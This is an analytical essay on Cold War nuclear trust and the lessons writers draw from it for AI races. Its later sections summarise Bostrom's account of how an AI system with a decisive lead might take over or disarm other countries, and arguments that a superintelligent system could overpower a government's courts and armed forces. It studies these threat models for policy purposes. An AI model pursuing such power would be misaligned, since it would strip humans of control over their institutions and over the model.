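A commitment problem arises when a promise fails to reassure because its maker could gain by breaking it later and nothing would stop them. James Fearon shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such a problem can cause war even between governments that understand each other perfectly.

In his model of preventive war, one state is growing stronger and the other is in relative decline. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ now and will be *p*₂, a larger number, from the next period on. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the other will concede to avoid fighting. It might promise today to ask for less, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. The declining state therefore has to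 compare a war now with a worse peace later, and it attacks if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

where *c* is its cost of fighting and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. Put simply, it attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power and war is cheap enough. Fearon stresses that it need not expect an attack later. It "fears the peace it will have to accept".

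Both governments partly resembled the declining state in Fearon's model. As long as the Soviet Union had no bomb and the American stockpile grew, Moscow could expect each year's bargain over Germany or Turkey to be worse than the last. Truman's restraint with nine bombs in 1946 could not bind him, or his successor, with several hundred in 1952. But the Soviet Union could instead build its own bomb, an option the model leaves out. The United States stood to lose its lead, but fighting to keep it would have meant losing Western Europe.

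Some bargains create a commitment problem because the thing being traded is a source of power. Fearon's example is from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Stalin seems to have wanted the islands to defend Leningrad, but the Finns feared that he would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. In 1946 Stalin was in much the same position as the Finns. The Americans wanted him to give up his uranium mines and his bomb project, which would have left him weaker in every later dispute, including any over when the Americans had to disarm.

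In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that preventive wars, preemptive attacks and fights over sources of power all stem from large, rapid shifts in the balance of power. This suggests dividing a dangerous bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much at once. Baruch's plan had stages, but the Americans would have given up their bombs near the end, so the stages would not have kept the two sides' losses in balance.

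Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that fear of preventive war can stop a state from arming. Most sudden shifts in power, they point out, come from deliberate weapons programmes, and a weaker state has good reason not to start one if the stronger state can see it and would gain by attacking. Preventive war becomes more likely when the stronger state cannot see what its rival is doing, because it may strike on suspicion. In the late 1940s the Americans could see very little of the Soviet project, but an attack would have required too great a sacrifice for them to launch one on suspicion alone.

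Stalin seems to have relied on American restraint. If Soviet leaders had expected the United States to bomb any country that tried to build an atomic weapon, they would hardly have let Molotov promise Soviet atomic energy in his speech of November 1945. The Soviet project may therefore be evidence of some confidence in American restraint, though Stalin might instead have feared an attack and thought it even more dangerous to have no bomb.

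### How much restraint could prove

A holder that wants to reassure a rival needs a costly signal, an act that a well-meaning state would take but an aggressive one would not, because it would have to give up too much. Words usually fail this test. Fearon shows that a listener should ignore a statement when the speaker loses nothing by making it, because every kind of government will say whatever brings the best treatment. He was writing about states that want to look willing to fight, while Truman was trying to reassure when he spoke of a sacred trust. But Truman faced the same difficulty, since a president who planned to dominate the world could have given that speech too.

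Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applies the idea of costly signals to reassurance. He finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are willing to run greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones are. A rival can then treat a state's willingness to take such risks as some evidence that it is trustworthy.

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. A rival starts by giving even odds that the holder is benign. After seeing the holder act, it estimates the probability that a benign holder would have done the same and the probability that an aggressive one would have. Because the rival started from even odds, its new confidence that the holder is benign is the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

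| What the holder does | Benign holders who would do it | Aggressive holders who would do it | Rival's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it means no harm | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| Does not attack while it has few bombs | 99% | 90% | about 52% |
| Makes a risky concession | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Restraint barely changes a rival's view of the holder, because an aggressive holder might also show it. Moscow learned little from the American refusal to wage preventive war for the same reason. The concession is persuasive because most aggressive holders would refuse to make it. A rival that sees no concession should therefore become more suspicious, although some of the holders it suspects will be harmless, since a fifth of benign holders would also refuse.

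The rival's initial confidence in the holder also matters. Jervis quotes Kennan's remark that the Communists hated Western governments "for what they were, regardless of what they did". A rival that began with only 10 per cent confidence would end with about 31 per cent after the same concession.

American restraint did little to build broader trust. Not attacking was some evidence that the United States would not attack later, but Stalin already thought an early attack unlikely. It was almost no evidence about whether the United States would use the bomb as leverage in diplomacy. A concession that limited the stockpile would have been better evidence on that point, because it would have given up some of the leverage.

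A rival can learn little about the holder's future governments from its present restraint or concessions. Suppose that each of five successive governments independently has a 90 per cent chance of being benign. The chance that all five are benign is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all five, the rival would have to be 99 per cent sure of each. Five is a realistic number for a Soviet planner thinking a generation ahead, because the United States had five presidents between summer 1945 and summer 1974.

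Successive American governments shared a constitution, an electorate and many officials, so they were not really independent of one another. This continuity would have reassured a rival that trusted those institutions. But a Soviet official who believed that capitalism itself made countries aggressive could have concluded that a decent president changed very little.

How confident the rival must be in the holder depends on how much worse it would be to be at the mercy of an aggressive holder than to build its own bomb. If it would be 50 times as bad, the rival should go without a bomb only if the chance that the holder is or will become aggressive is less than one in 50. The rival would have to be more than 98 per cent sure of the holder, so even the concession that raised its confidence to 80 per cent would not be enough to stop it from building a bomb. The factor of 50 is arbitrary, but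 a government that had just come through the war with Germany would probably not have chosen a small one.

### Would a larger concession have been a signal or a gift?

A rival learns nothing about the holder's intentions from a concession that an aggressive holder would have made as readily as a benign one, however useful the concession is. Wolfers considered several things the United States might do with its monopoly before losing it. They make good test cases, though he was asking what the United States could gain from each rather than what each would reveal about its intentions.

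One option was to give bombs to other members of the United Nations and help the Soviet Union build atomic plants. This would have been a very convincing signal, because no government bent on domination would have done it. But the Soviet Union would then have had its own bombs and no longer needed to trust American intentions. Wolfers expected the United States to gain some goodwill but nothing lasting, because Moscow would offer only promises that it would make just as readily after building a bomb by itself.

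Another option was to scrap every American bomb and plant in exchange for guarantees that nobody else would build any. Wolfers thought this would make cheating almost irresistible, because the cheater would become the only country with the bomb. Scrapping them would have been a stronger signal than anything Truman offered, but Moscow would still have known that American engineers could rebuild them.

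In November 1945 Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, suggested that the United States give its bombs to an international police force with five bases. Wolfers pointed out that in a war between the two great powers, both would rush to seize those bombs, so the plan's effect depended on where the bases were. If the United States could easily reach them, it would in effect keep its monopoly. An aggressive government could have made that offer with almost as little sacrifice as a benign one.

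A halt to bomb production with a fixed date, close to what Stimson had proposed, comes nearer to meeting Kydd's condition. In 1946, a government that hoped to dominate the Soviet Union would have needed many more bombs, so a halt would have wrecked its plans. One that only wanted security would have lost some protection against the Red Army, but might have accepted this for a chance at an agreement. To verify the halt, however, Moscow would have needed observers at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and Congress was unwilling to tell even the British what went on there.

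A large concession could also have encouraged Stalin to demand more. In 1946 Litvinov, the veteran Soviet diplomat, privately told the CBS correspondent Richard Hottelet that his government would answer Western concessions with further demands, as Jervis recounts. When Byrnes proposed the Moscow conference in late 1945, Stalin saw it as a retreat forced by his own firmness. A halt to bomb production might have persuaded him that the Americans were less dangerous, but also that they would give way elsewhere. Truman would have had to show that he did not want to exploit the Soviet Union but would still fight if it tried to exploit the United States, and most gestures that made one of these more believable would have made the other less so.

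Scholars disagree about whether a benign state can usually overcome such difficulties. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe the two main positions. Offensive realists believe that states have to assume the worst about one another, so even two harmless states will compete. Their critics reply that a benign state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to convince a rival without being too risky. The atomic monopoly was a hard case for the critics. Releasing scientific information was safe but unconvincing, especially as Soviet spies already had much of it. Nearly everyone in Washington was afraid to give up the bombs, though doing so would have been convincing. The best option between these two was to halt production, which the United States never tried.

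### The agreements of 1968 and 1972

The two governments eventually reached agreements on nuclear weapons. By then the Soviet Union had a large arsenal that could survive an American attack and strike back, a capability Jervis dates to the mid-1960s. Vulnerability was now fully mutual, because Moscow could threaten American cities as well as America's allies.

Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as part of a tacit partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union against the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to pass on the technology, and the other signatories agreed not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect civilian nuclear plants. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but set no deadline.

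Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. The timing fits this argument, but the treaty is a weak test of whether vulnerability helped the superpowers trust each other, because two governments can agree to keep a weapon from others while fearing each other as much as before. Most of the treaty's demands fell on countries without the bomb, and it required very little of the superpowers. They also had a more immediate motive to agree. President John F. Kennedy had warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and Moscow particularly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

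The agreements that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972 are a better test, because they restricted the superpowers themselves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and limited those on submarines. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 launchers on land and the United States with 1,054, though the Americans had more bombers and more warheads. Neither government admitted foreign inspectors. Each relied mainly on satellites to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them.

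In the treaty of 1972, both governments agreed to limit their defences, which left most of their people exposed to attack. Frederick Dunn, in his introduction to *The Absolute Weapon*, had recalled that under the Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1748, two English lords went to France as hostages until Britain kept its promise to return Cape Breton Island. Schelling later compared the nuclear balance to an exchange of hostages on a huge scale, with each country's people as the hostages.

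Mutual vulnerability made an agreement easier because a mistake about the other side would do less harm. In the invented example, the rival's loss from misplaced trust was 50 times what it would save by going without a bomb. Suppose instead that a government with a secure arsenal is considering a limit on missile defences, and its loss from misplaced trust would be only twice what the limit would save. It would need to be only a little over 50 per cent sure that it could trust its partner. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, as the treaty allowed. A rival has to fear this kind of policy change under a later government, but Russia was not left defenceless because it could still retaliate after an attack.

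Verification as well as vulnerability had changed since 1946. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so the superpowers could count each other's missile silos without the resident inspectors that Gromyko had refused. The partial test ban of 1963 is evidence that verification mattered apart from vulnerability, because Moscow signed it before its means of retaliation were secure. The treaty outlawed nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. Fermi and Rabi had relied on the same kind of detection when they proposed a pledge against the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

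Politics had also changed by 1972. Stalin had been dead for 19 years, and the American and Soviet governments had come to accept the division of Germany, which had been their most dangerous dispute. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Nixon had visited Beijing three months before he went to Moscow, so each superpower had a new reason to want the other's goodwill. Both were also spending enormous sums on missiles.

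So much changed in the same decade that nobody can say how much each change contributed. Stalin's death was not enough by itself, since ten years passed before the test ban and nearly twenty before the limits on missiles. Vulnerability is a more plausible explanation for the agreement on missile defences. A Soviet Union that could not retaliate would have had nothing to preserve by limiting American interceptors, and the United States would have had little reason to accept such limits.

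The agreements neither required nor created much trust. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wrote in their memoirs that they had pursued better relations while trying to reduce Soviet influence in the Third World. Soviet leaders kept supporting revolutions there. The 1972 agreement did not forbid putting several warheads on each missile, and both countries did so. By Robichaud's count, they still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

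### Would another Soviet government have answered differently?

Jervis thinks Stalin's outlook was enough to explain the start of the Cold War, though perhaps not necessary for it. Stalin regarded rivals as mortal threats all his life, and he needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. Jervis accepts that the United States could have done more to calm Soviet fears, but he cannot imagine any reasonable step that would have persuaded Moscow to do without its own bomb. He asks how "Stalin of all people" could have felt secure when only the capitalists knew how to make the bomb.

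In a 2005 book on trust, Kydd also put most of the blame on Moscow, judging that the United States had been trustworthy and the Soviet Union had not. This is less clear-cut in his own models, where a strong state is more likely to expand whatever its character, because it has less to fear from resistance. The United States was the stronger of the two in 1945, so a cautious Soviet government that knew nothing about Truman except his country's power would have had some reason to worry.

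A more liberal Soviet government would probably have wanted a bomb as well, since Britain built one while allied to the United States, and France and China, which had also had nuclear-armed allies, tested their own. But West Germany, Japan and Sweden could all have built bombs and chose not to, so the later record does not support Wolfers's suggestion that no powerful country would willingly accept inferiority. Robichaud attributes such decisions partly to American guarantees, along with international controls, the threat of sanctions and a growing belief that the weapon was illegitimate. None of this was available to the Soviet Union in 1946, when the only country that could have offered it nuclear protection was the United States, the country it feared.

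A different Soviet government might have accepted Byrnes's treaty on Germany, admitted some inspectors, or given way over Bulgaria without treating it as a test of nerve. The two countries might then have had a much milder rivalry, though both would still have had atomic bombs. Stalin's successors moved only partly in this direction. Jervis finds that they saw better prospects for peace, partly because their own arsenal was growing, but still seized opportunities to expand. In January 1967 Gromyko, by then foreign minister, told the Soviet leadership that American policy aimed to preserve the status quo in the world. The Americans saw their policy in much the same way, but that aim did not reassure Gromyko, because he thought the status quo was bound to give way to socialism.

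Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, changed this. He abandoned the idea that world politics was a struggle between classes. In 1987 he agreed to a treaty that let American inspectors visit Soviet missile bases. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe without waiting for the West to do the same. Those cuts would have badly set back a government that hoped to invade West Germany or hold Eastern Europe by force. Kydd uses Gorbachev's policy to illustrate how reassurance can work.

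Gorbachev also took the risks that had worried American officials in 1946. Critics of the United States argue that it met his concessions with more demands until the Warsaw Pact and then the Soviet Union collapsed. But he still had thousands of nuclear warheads, so he could withdraw the tanks and still be able to retaliate if the Soviet Union were attacked.

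## 2014–2026: what writers on AI take from the monopoly

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined the term "decisive strategic advantage" and asked why the United States had not turned its atomic monopoly into lasting rule over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's chapter on the subject, describes two ways the United States might have tried. It could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike, and carried out the threat if necessary. Or it could have used the monopoly to set up a world government with the power to stop anyone else from building a bomb. Either might have created what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority that nobody can challenge.

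Bostrom thought an AI system with a similar lead would be much less likely to hold back than the Americans were. People are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a government will rarely risk all its territory to gain a tenth more. Governments are also made up of people who disagree. A group with 60 per cent support might crush the other 40 per cent, but its members would then have to worry about turning on one another. An atomic attack in the 1940s would also have killed a great many people, cost a lot of money and perhaps lost the government public support. An AI system might accept such gambles, have no factions, and find a way to disarm other countries without killing anyone.

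All of these reasons appear in the American record. NSC 68, for example, objected that a war would probably mean losing Western Europe and that many Americans would doubt it was just. But for most of the monopoly the United States also had too few bombs to win, so it never had to turn down an easy victory. Its restraint is therefore poor evidence of what people do with a decisive lead.

Dialogue Review also gets some of the history wrong. It attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan to Stalin's fear that the West would outvote him and his "Warsaw Pact allies", but the Warsaw Pact did not exist until 1955.

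### How writers on AI use the nuclear comparison

The comparison has since become common enough for Hatz to review 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation to give advice about AI. Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and the bomb are very different. Some writers use concepts such as deterrence to specify how competition over AI would differ from nuclear competition. Others draw warnings from what failed. Still others cite the proposals of the 1940s to show that serious people once considered ideas that would normally sound extreme. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, for instance, revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and suggested a version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. Cullen O'Keefe modelled "Chips for Peace" on President Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Under his proposal, member countries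 would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely, and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

Few of the 43 works deal with the monopoly itself. Hatz discusses about half a dozen under the early history of nuclear technology, and some of those concentrate on the years before the first test. Most of the rest draw on deterrence theory, later arms control treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency or the regulation of nuclear power. She notices that the focus shifts over time from the 1940s to these later institutions. They developed when several countries had nuclear weapons, so studying them reveals little about how a rival treats the only country with a weapon.

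Hatz searched only for works in English, so her review cannot show how Chinese-language writers interpret the monopoly, which an American government hoping to reassure China would need to know. The English-language discussion has continued in 2026 with the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, which reports on a roundtable held that February. Atomic scientists founded the Federation after Hiroshima.

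### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes that some country will get far ahead in AI and asks which one it should be. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he imagines billions of AI systems doing the work of scientists and engineers and compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. In his view, a dictatorship that built superintelligence first could impose its will abroad and use robot police and soldiers to stay in power permanently at home.

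Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it could control its systems, but one two months ahead would press on for fear of being overtaken. Hatz describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which gives this argument some support. Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty, because any country that broke it might win before the others could respond. He wants an alliance of democracies to get well ahead and make everyone else follow safety rules.

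*The Manhattan Trap* quotes an October 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, leaving the United States without an equal. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) also recalls America's short-lived atomic monopoly, and argues for clear federal rules on AI to secure American leadership.

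The most direct appeal to American restraint circulated in 2026 under Elon Musk's name. *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn’t Building the Bomb* (Huffman, 2026) reproduced a 13 May post on X that quotes Musk as saying the United States could have taken over any country after the Second World War, but helped to rebuild Europe and Japan instead. The post goes on to a prediction that AI will give a handful of people an advantage that makes the nuclear monopoly "look quaint", and a question about whether readers would rather see that power go to a country that conquered when it could or to one that rebuilt when it did not have to.

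Musk did say the words about the monopoly, but the X user added the comparison with AI. The words come from a November 2023 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Fridman asked how the United States and China could avoid a war. Musk replied that China had mostly kept to itself through its history, and cited the United States as another powerful country that had not tried to conquer others. He called American conduct after 1945 "almost unprecedented" and praised the Berlin airlift as a conspicuous act of kindness.

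Musk also said the Americans would not have had to lose any soldiers. The Harmon committee expected the opposite in 1949, when it found that bombing 70 Soviet cities would not seriously slow the Red Army's first advance. Several of Huffman's readers raised similar doubts. One pointed out how few bombs there were, another that bombing a country is not the same as occupying it, and a third that the United States rebuilt its former enemies because it needed allies against communism. The last objection matters most for trust, because Stalin was right that the Marshall Plan was building a hostile bloc, even though it was also generous.

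Still, a democracy held a frightening weapon alone for four years without trying to conquer anyone, and its allies mostly wanted more of its power. The pace at which it built bombs also gives Aschenbrenner better evidence than Musk's remark does. The Americans built slowly in the first years, when they thought they were comfortably ahead, and much faster after the Soviet test. Their lead seems to have made them less hurried, though shortages of parts and trained staff also held them back. But they badly overestimated how long the lead would last, and a government that plans to pause for six months near the end needs to know how close its rival is.

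Aschenbrenner's account of nuclear diplomacy is less reliable. He writes that the United States used its lead to enforce safety rules, offering help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for promises not to build weapons, and calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". But the American attempt to control the technology during the monopoly failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968, by which time the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs. American and Soviet power both helped sustain the treaty, which makes it a better precedent for two rivals who cooperate because neither can dominate the other.

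It is also unclear whether a democracy would stay restrained if its lead were as large as Aschenbrenner expects. In the 1940s the people who controlled the bomb had to answer to Congress, voters and one another. Zaidi and Dafoe recount the "Admirals' Revolt" of 1949, when senior naval officers told a congressional committee that the air force's plan for an atomic blitz was immoral and could not defeat the Soviet Union. The admirals wanted the air force's funding, but their testimony gave Congress a reason to question the plan. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that an AI system able to defeat any foreign army could also overpower the courts, Congress and the American armed forces. Their shorter article for AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), adds that this would be dangerous even if the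 first people in control were benevolent, because a corrupt official or a coup could put someone else in charge. Aschenbrenner sees the same danger in a dictatorship, and writes that anyone with such power would face a "terrible temptation" to use it.

### Whether a bid for monopoly would provoke an attack

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that if a state rushed to build superintelligence, its rivals would have strong reasons to stop the project before it succeeded. The state might lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Its good intentions would not protect them in either case.

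Hendrycks and his co-authors think states could fairly easily stop a rival's attempt at an AI monopoly. They might secretly sabotage the training of an AI system, launch a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since each great power could do this to the others, none could safely try for a monopoly. The authors call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

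The atomic monopoly supports the first half of this argument, because Stalin reacted to what the Americans could do, whatever they said they intended. But he reacted by building his own bomb. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project stole its secrets, and none is known to have tried to sabotage it.

The theory needs examples of a country that is behind attacking the leader. The monopoly did not produce one, and in both examples in *Superintelligence Strategy*, people on the stronger side were thinking about stopping a weaker country from catching up. The first is Bertrand Russell, who according to the paper proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. That account is contested, since in public he proposed an ultimatum that he hoped Moscow would accept. The second is the American government's discussion of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

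Katzke and Futerman offer a possible explanation. They argue that a race for superintelligence risks a great-power war unless at least one of three conditions holds: the rivals do not realise what is at stake, the leader can keep its project secret, or the rivals think they can still win. The last condition held for Stalin after 1945. He had good spies, captured uranium and capable physicists, and expected to have a bomb long before the next great war. Attacking the United States would have been hopeless and unnecessary. If Chinese leaders thought they were a year or two from catching up, they too might try to catch up rather than attack. They would have more reason to consider sabotage if they believed that the first country to build superintelligence would stay ahead for good.

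Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" could encourage that belief. Katzke and Futerman say it would give Beijing and Moscow good reason to fear for their security. They point out that Chinese strategists write of "asymmetric strategic stability", meaning that a weaker nuclear power is safe as long as each side can still hurt the other. The permanent American lead Amodei describes would end that safety.

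*The Manhattan Trap* nonetheless ends in favour of cooperation, because Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a "trust dilemma". In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that nobody race, and will race only if it expects the other to. One can write the choice with four values. Let *R* be what a government gains if both sides hold back, *T* what it gains by racing alone, *P* what it gains if both race, and *S* what it gains by holding back while the other races. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p*, it should hold back too when

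*p*(*R* − *T*) > (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*).

Being the only one to hold back is the worst outcome, so *P* is larger than *S*. If *R* is much larger than *T*, a moderate *p* is enough to justify holding back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work without perfect inspection. If *T* is larger than *R*, a side does better by not holding back, however confident it is that the other side will.

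The American negotiators of 1946 seem to have ranked *T* above *R*. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his associates thought their plan was the best the United States could offer and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. They expected to remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades without a deal, so more trust in Moscow would not have changed their minds. Katzke and Futerman can answer that superintelligence is different, since the winner might lose control of its own system or its own democracy, which makes *T* much smaller. That may be right, but a government will act on it only if it believes it, and Aschenbrenner plainly thinks coming second would be worse.

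Their AI Frontiers article opens by saying that the bomb gave the United States "unparalleled international influence", which goes beyond the evidence. American influence after 1945 was enormous, but it came mostly from money, industry and alliances, and the bomb won few concessions from Moscow.

### Offers that would keep the leader ahead

The leader in a dangerous race might offer to share control of the technology. Benjamin Boudreaux, Edward Geist and two colleagues examine the Baruch Plan as such an offer in *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (RAND, 2025). According to Hatz, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that a country cannot expect its rivals to see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in that country's lead. They also think a broad agreement is unlikely until the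 major powers share an idea of what stability between them would mean once they have advanced AI.

The order of steps in the Baruch Plan supports them, since the United States would have given up its bombs near the end and on no fixed date. China could raise the same objection to "Chips for Peace". If a US-led club decided who could buy advanced chips, China might reasonably ask whether the club existed to make AI safe or to keep China behind.

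Zaidi and Dafoe draw a wider set of lessons, many of them about the leading state's domestic politics. They found that the American plan needed the support of "realists", their term for people who put national power first. Some realists hoped to look responsible to the public and blame Moscow if the talks failed, and Byrnes wanted to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. Realists can get a radical proposal adopted, but they are likely to drop it when circumstances change. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for allies among officials about to leave office, as Stimson was in September 1945, because they have less to lose by backing an idealistic plan.

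Some writers on AI also warn about secrecy. Groves controlled most of the information about the bomb, so he could tell his critics that they did not know enough to disagree, and his overconfident forecasts shaped Truman's idea of how long the monopoly would last. A government that kept its AI projects as secret might make a poor offer because its negotiators did not know how far ahead it was.

Zaidi and Dafoe are careful not to claim too much from one case. They focus on the American side because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions, which limits what their paper can show about why Moscow refused. Some other writers blame Soviet attitudes more than American terms. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the Baruch Plan as an example of countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even for the good of humanity. Signore Galilei's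 blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), also posted on the forum LessWrong as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, describes a rival afraid of losing its chance to get the technology. Galilei concludes that agreements are especially hard to reach with dictatorships, and that an agency with limited powers may be more feasible than a single body in control of everything.

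These explanations lead to different advice. The leader should offer to give something up earlier if the terms were the problem, and ask for less intrusive inspection if the problem was sovereignty. The record supports both explanations, since Gromyko objected to foreign ownership of Soviet plants as well as to letting the Americans disarm last. Galilei is right that Stalin wanted his own bomb. But the remark that negotiators can act "in the best faith" and still fail is generous to Baruch's team if they preferred no agreement. A fairer offer would have given Stalin less of an excuse to refuse, and the Americans would have learned more about what he wanted.

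### The argument that nuclear weapons would still protect a rival

James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems helps to explain why Stalin could not rely on American promises, doubts that AI will produce a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. He argues this in one of the five papers in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. In his view, the bomb changed world politics because a state could now destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and it has kept building them despite the enormous American arsenal.

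To overturn this, a country with advanced AI would need either a first strike that destroyed almost every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real enemy. AI might improve the planning but could not supply the missing test data, so its estimate of success would be hard to trust. The enemy could also add decoys, randomize its movements, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

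A missile shield would face similar problems. Even if it worked, the enemy could hide small bombs in the attacker's country or send them into its ports on underwater drones. Fearon also doubts that AI could quickly turn a brilliant design into a working army, since people would still have to build factories, settle disputes between organisations and train with the new equipment. He concludes that the fear that China will get there first does not justify a frantic arms race or a preventive attack. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups to make biological weapons and spread distrust.

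The monopoly strongly supports Fearon's argument. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons and was recovering from a ruinous war, yet the United States could not easily have imposed its will on it. China today can retaliate against American cities, so an American government would need a far greater advantage than Truman had. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that a country either has the bomb or does not, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually. Their contrast is too sharp for the 1940s, because the Americans could do little with their few bombs in 1946 and a good deal more with the stockpile of 1949.

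Aschenbrenner disagrees with Fearon about almost every step. He expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Nobody can test either forecast yet. Fearon's argument depends on the weaker country having time to add decoys and hide its weapons, and he accepts that AI could make existing forces more vulnerable in the meantime. The argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons. Most countries have none, and Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well in battle may be able to seize territory from them.

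Even if Fearon is right, governments might not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders act on what they think a technology can do, so they might attack for fear of an AI-enabled first strike that was impossible. Sarah Kreps therefore sees the greatest danger in the uncertain years before very capable AI arrives, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because each side would know how its capabilities compared with the other's. The Soviet experience gives her proposal little support, since Stalin's spies told him that the Americans had only a handful of bombs and he still went on building his own as fast as he could.

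In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani side with Fearon. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and suggests that the president might well doubt it. A cautious president would probably not order an attack. But Chinese planners would have to guess whether every later president would be as cautious.

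## How far the comparison with AI holds, and what could reassure a rival

During the atomic monopoly, the American government owned all the atomic bombs. In late 2026, several American companies own the most capable AI systems, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and both countries have nuclear weapons. A rival today would lose less by misjudging the leader than Stalin would have, which makes trust easier. But it is less clear who the leader is, and the rival can see less of what the leader is doing.

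| | Atomic monopoly | AI in late 2026 | Effect on a rival's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the lead | Four years | A few months to a year | Easier, unless a short lead can become permanent |
| Rival's power to retaliate | None against American cities | Nuclear weapons | Easier |
| Who builds the technology | One government project | Competing private companies | Mostly harder |
| Sign that a rival has crossed the threshold | Radioactive debris | None that everyone accepts | Harder |
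| Civilian uses | Few as yet | Very many | Harder to verify limits, easier to offer benefits |
| Holder's control of the technology | Not in doubt | In doubt | Harder, though both sides share the danger |

### A shorter lead over a rival that can retaliate

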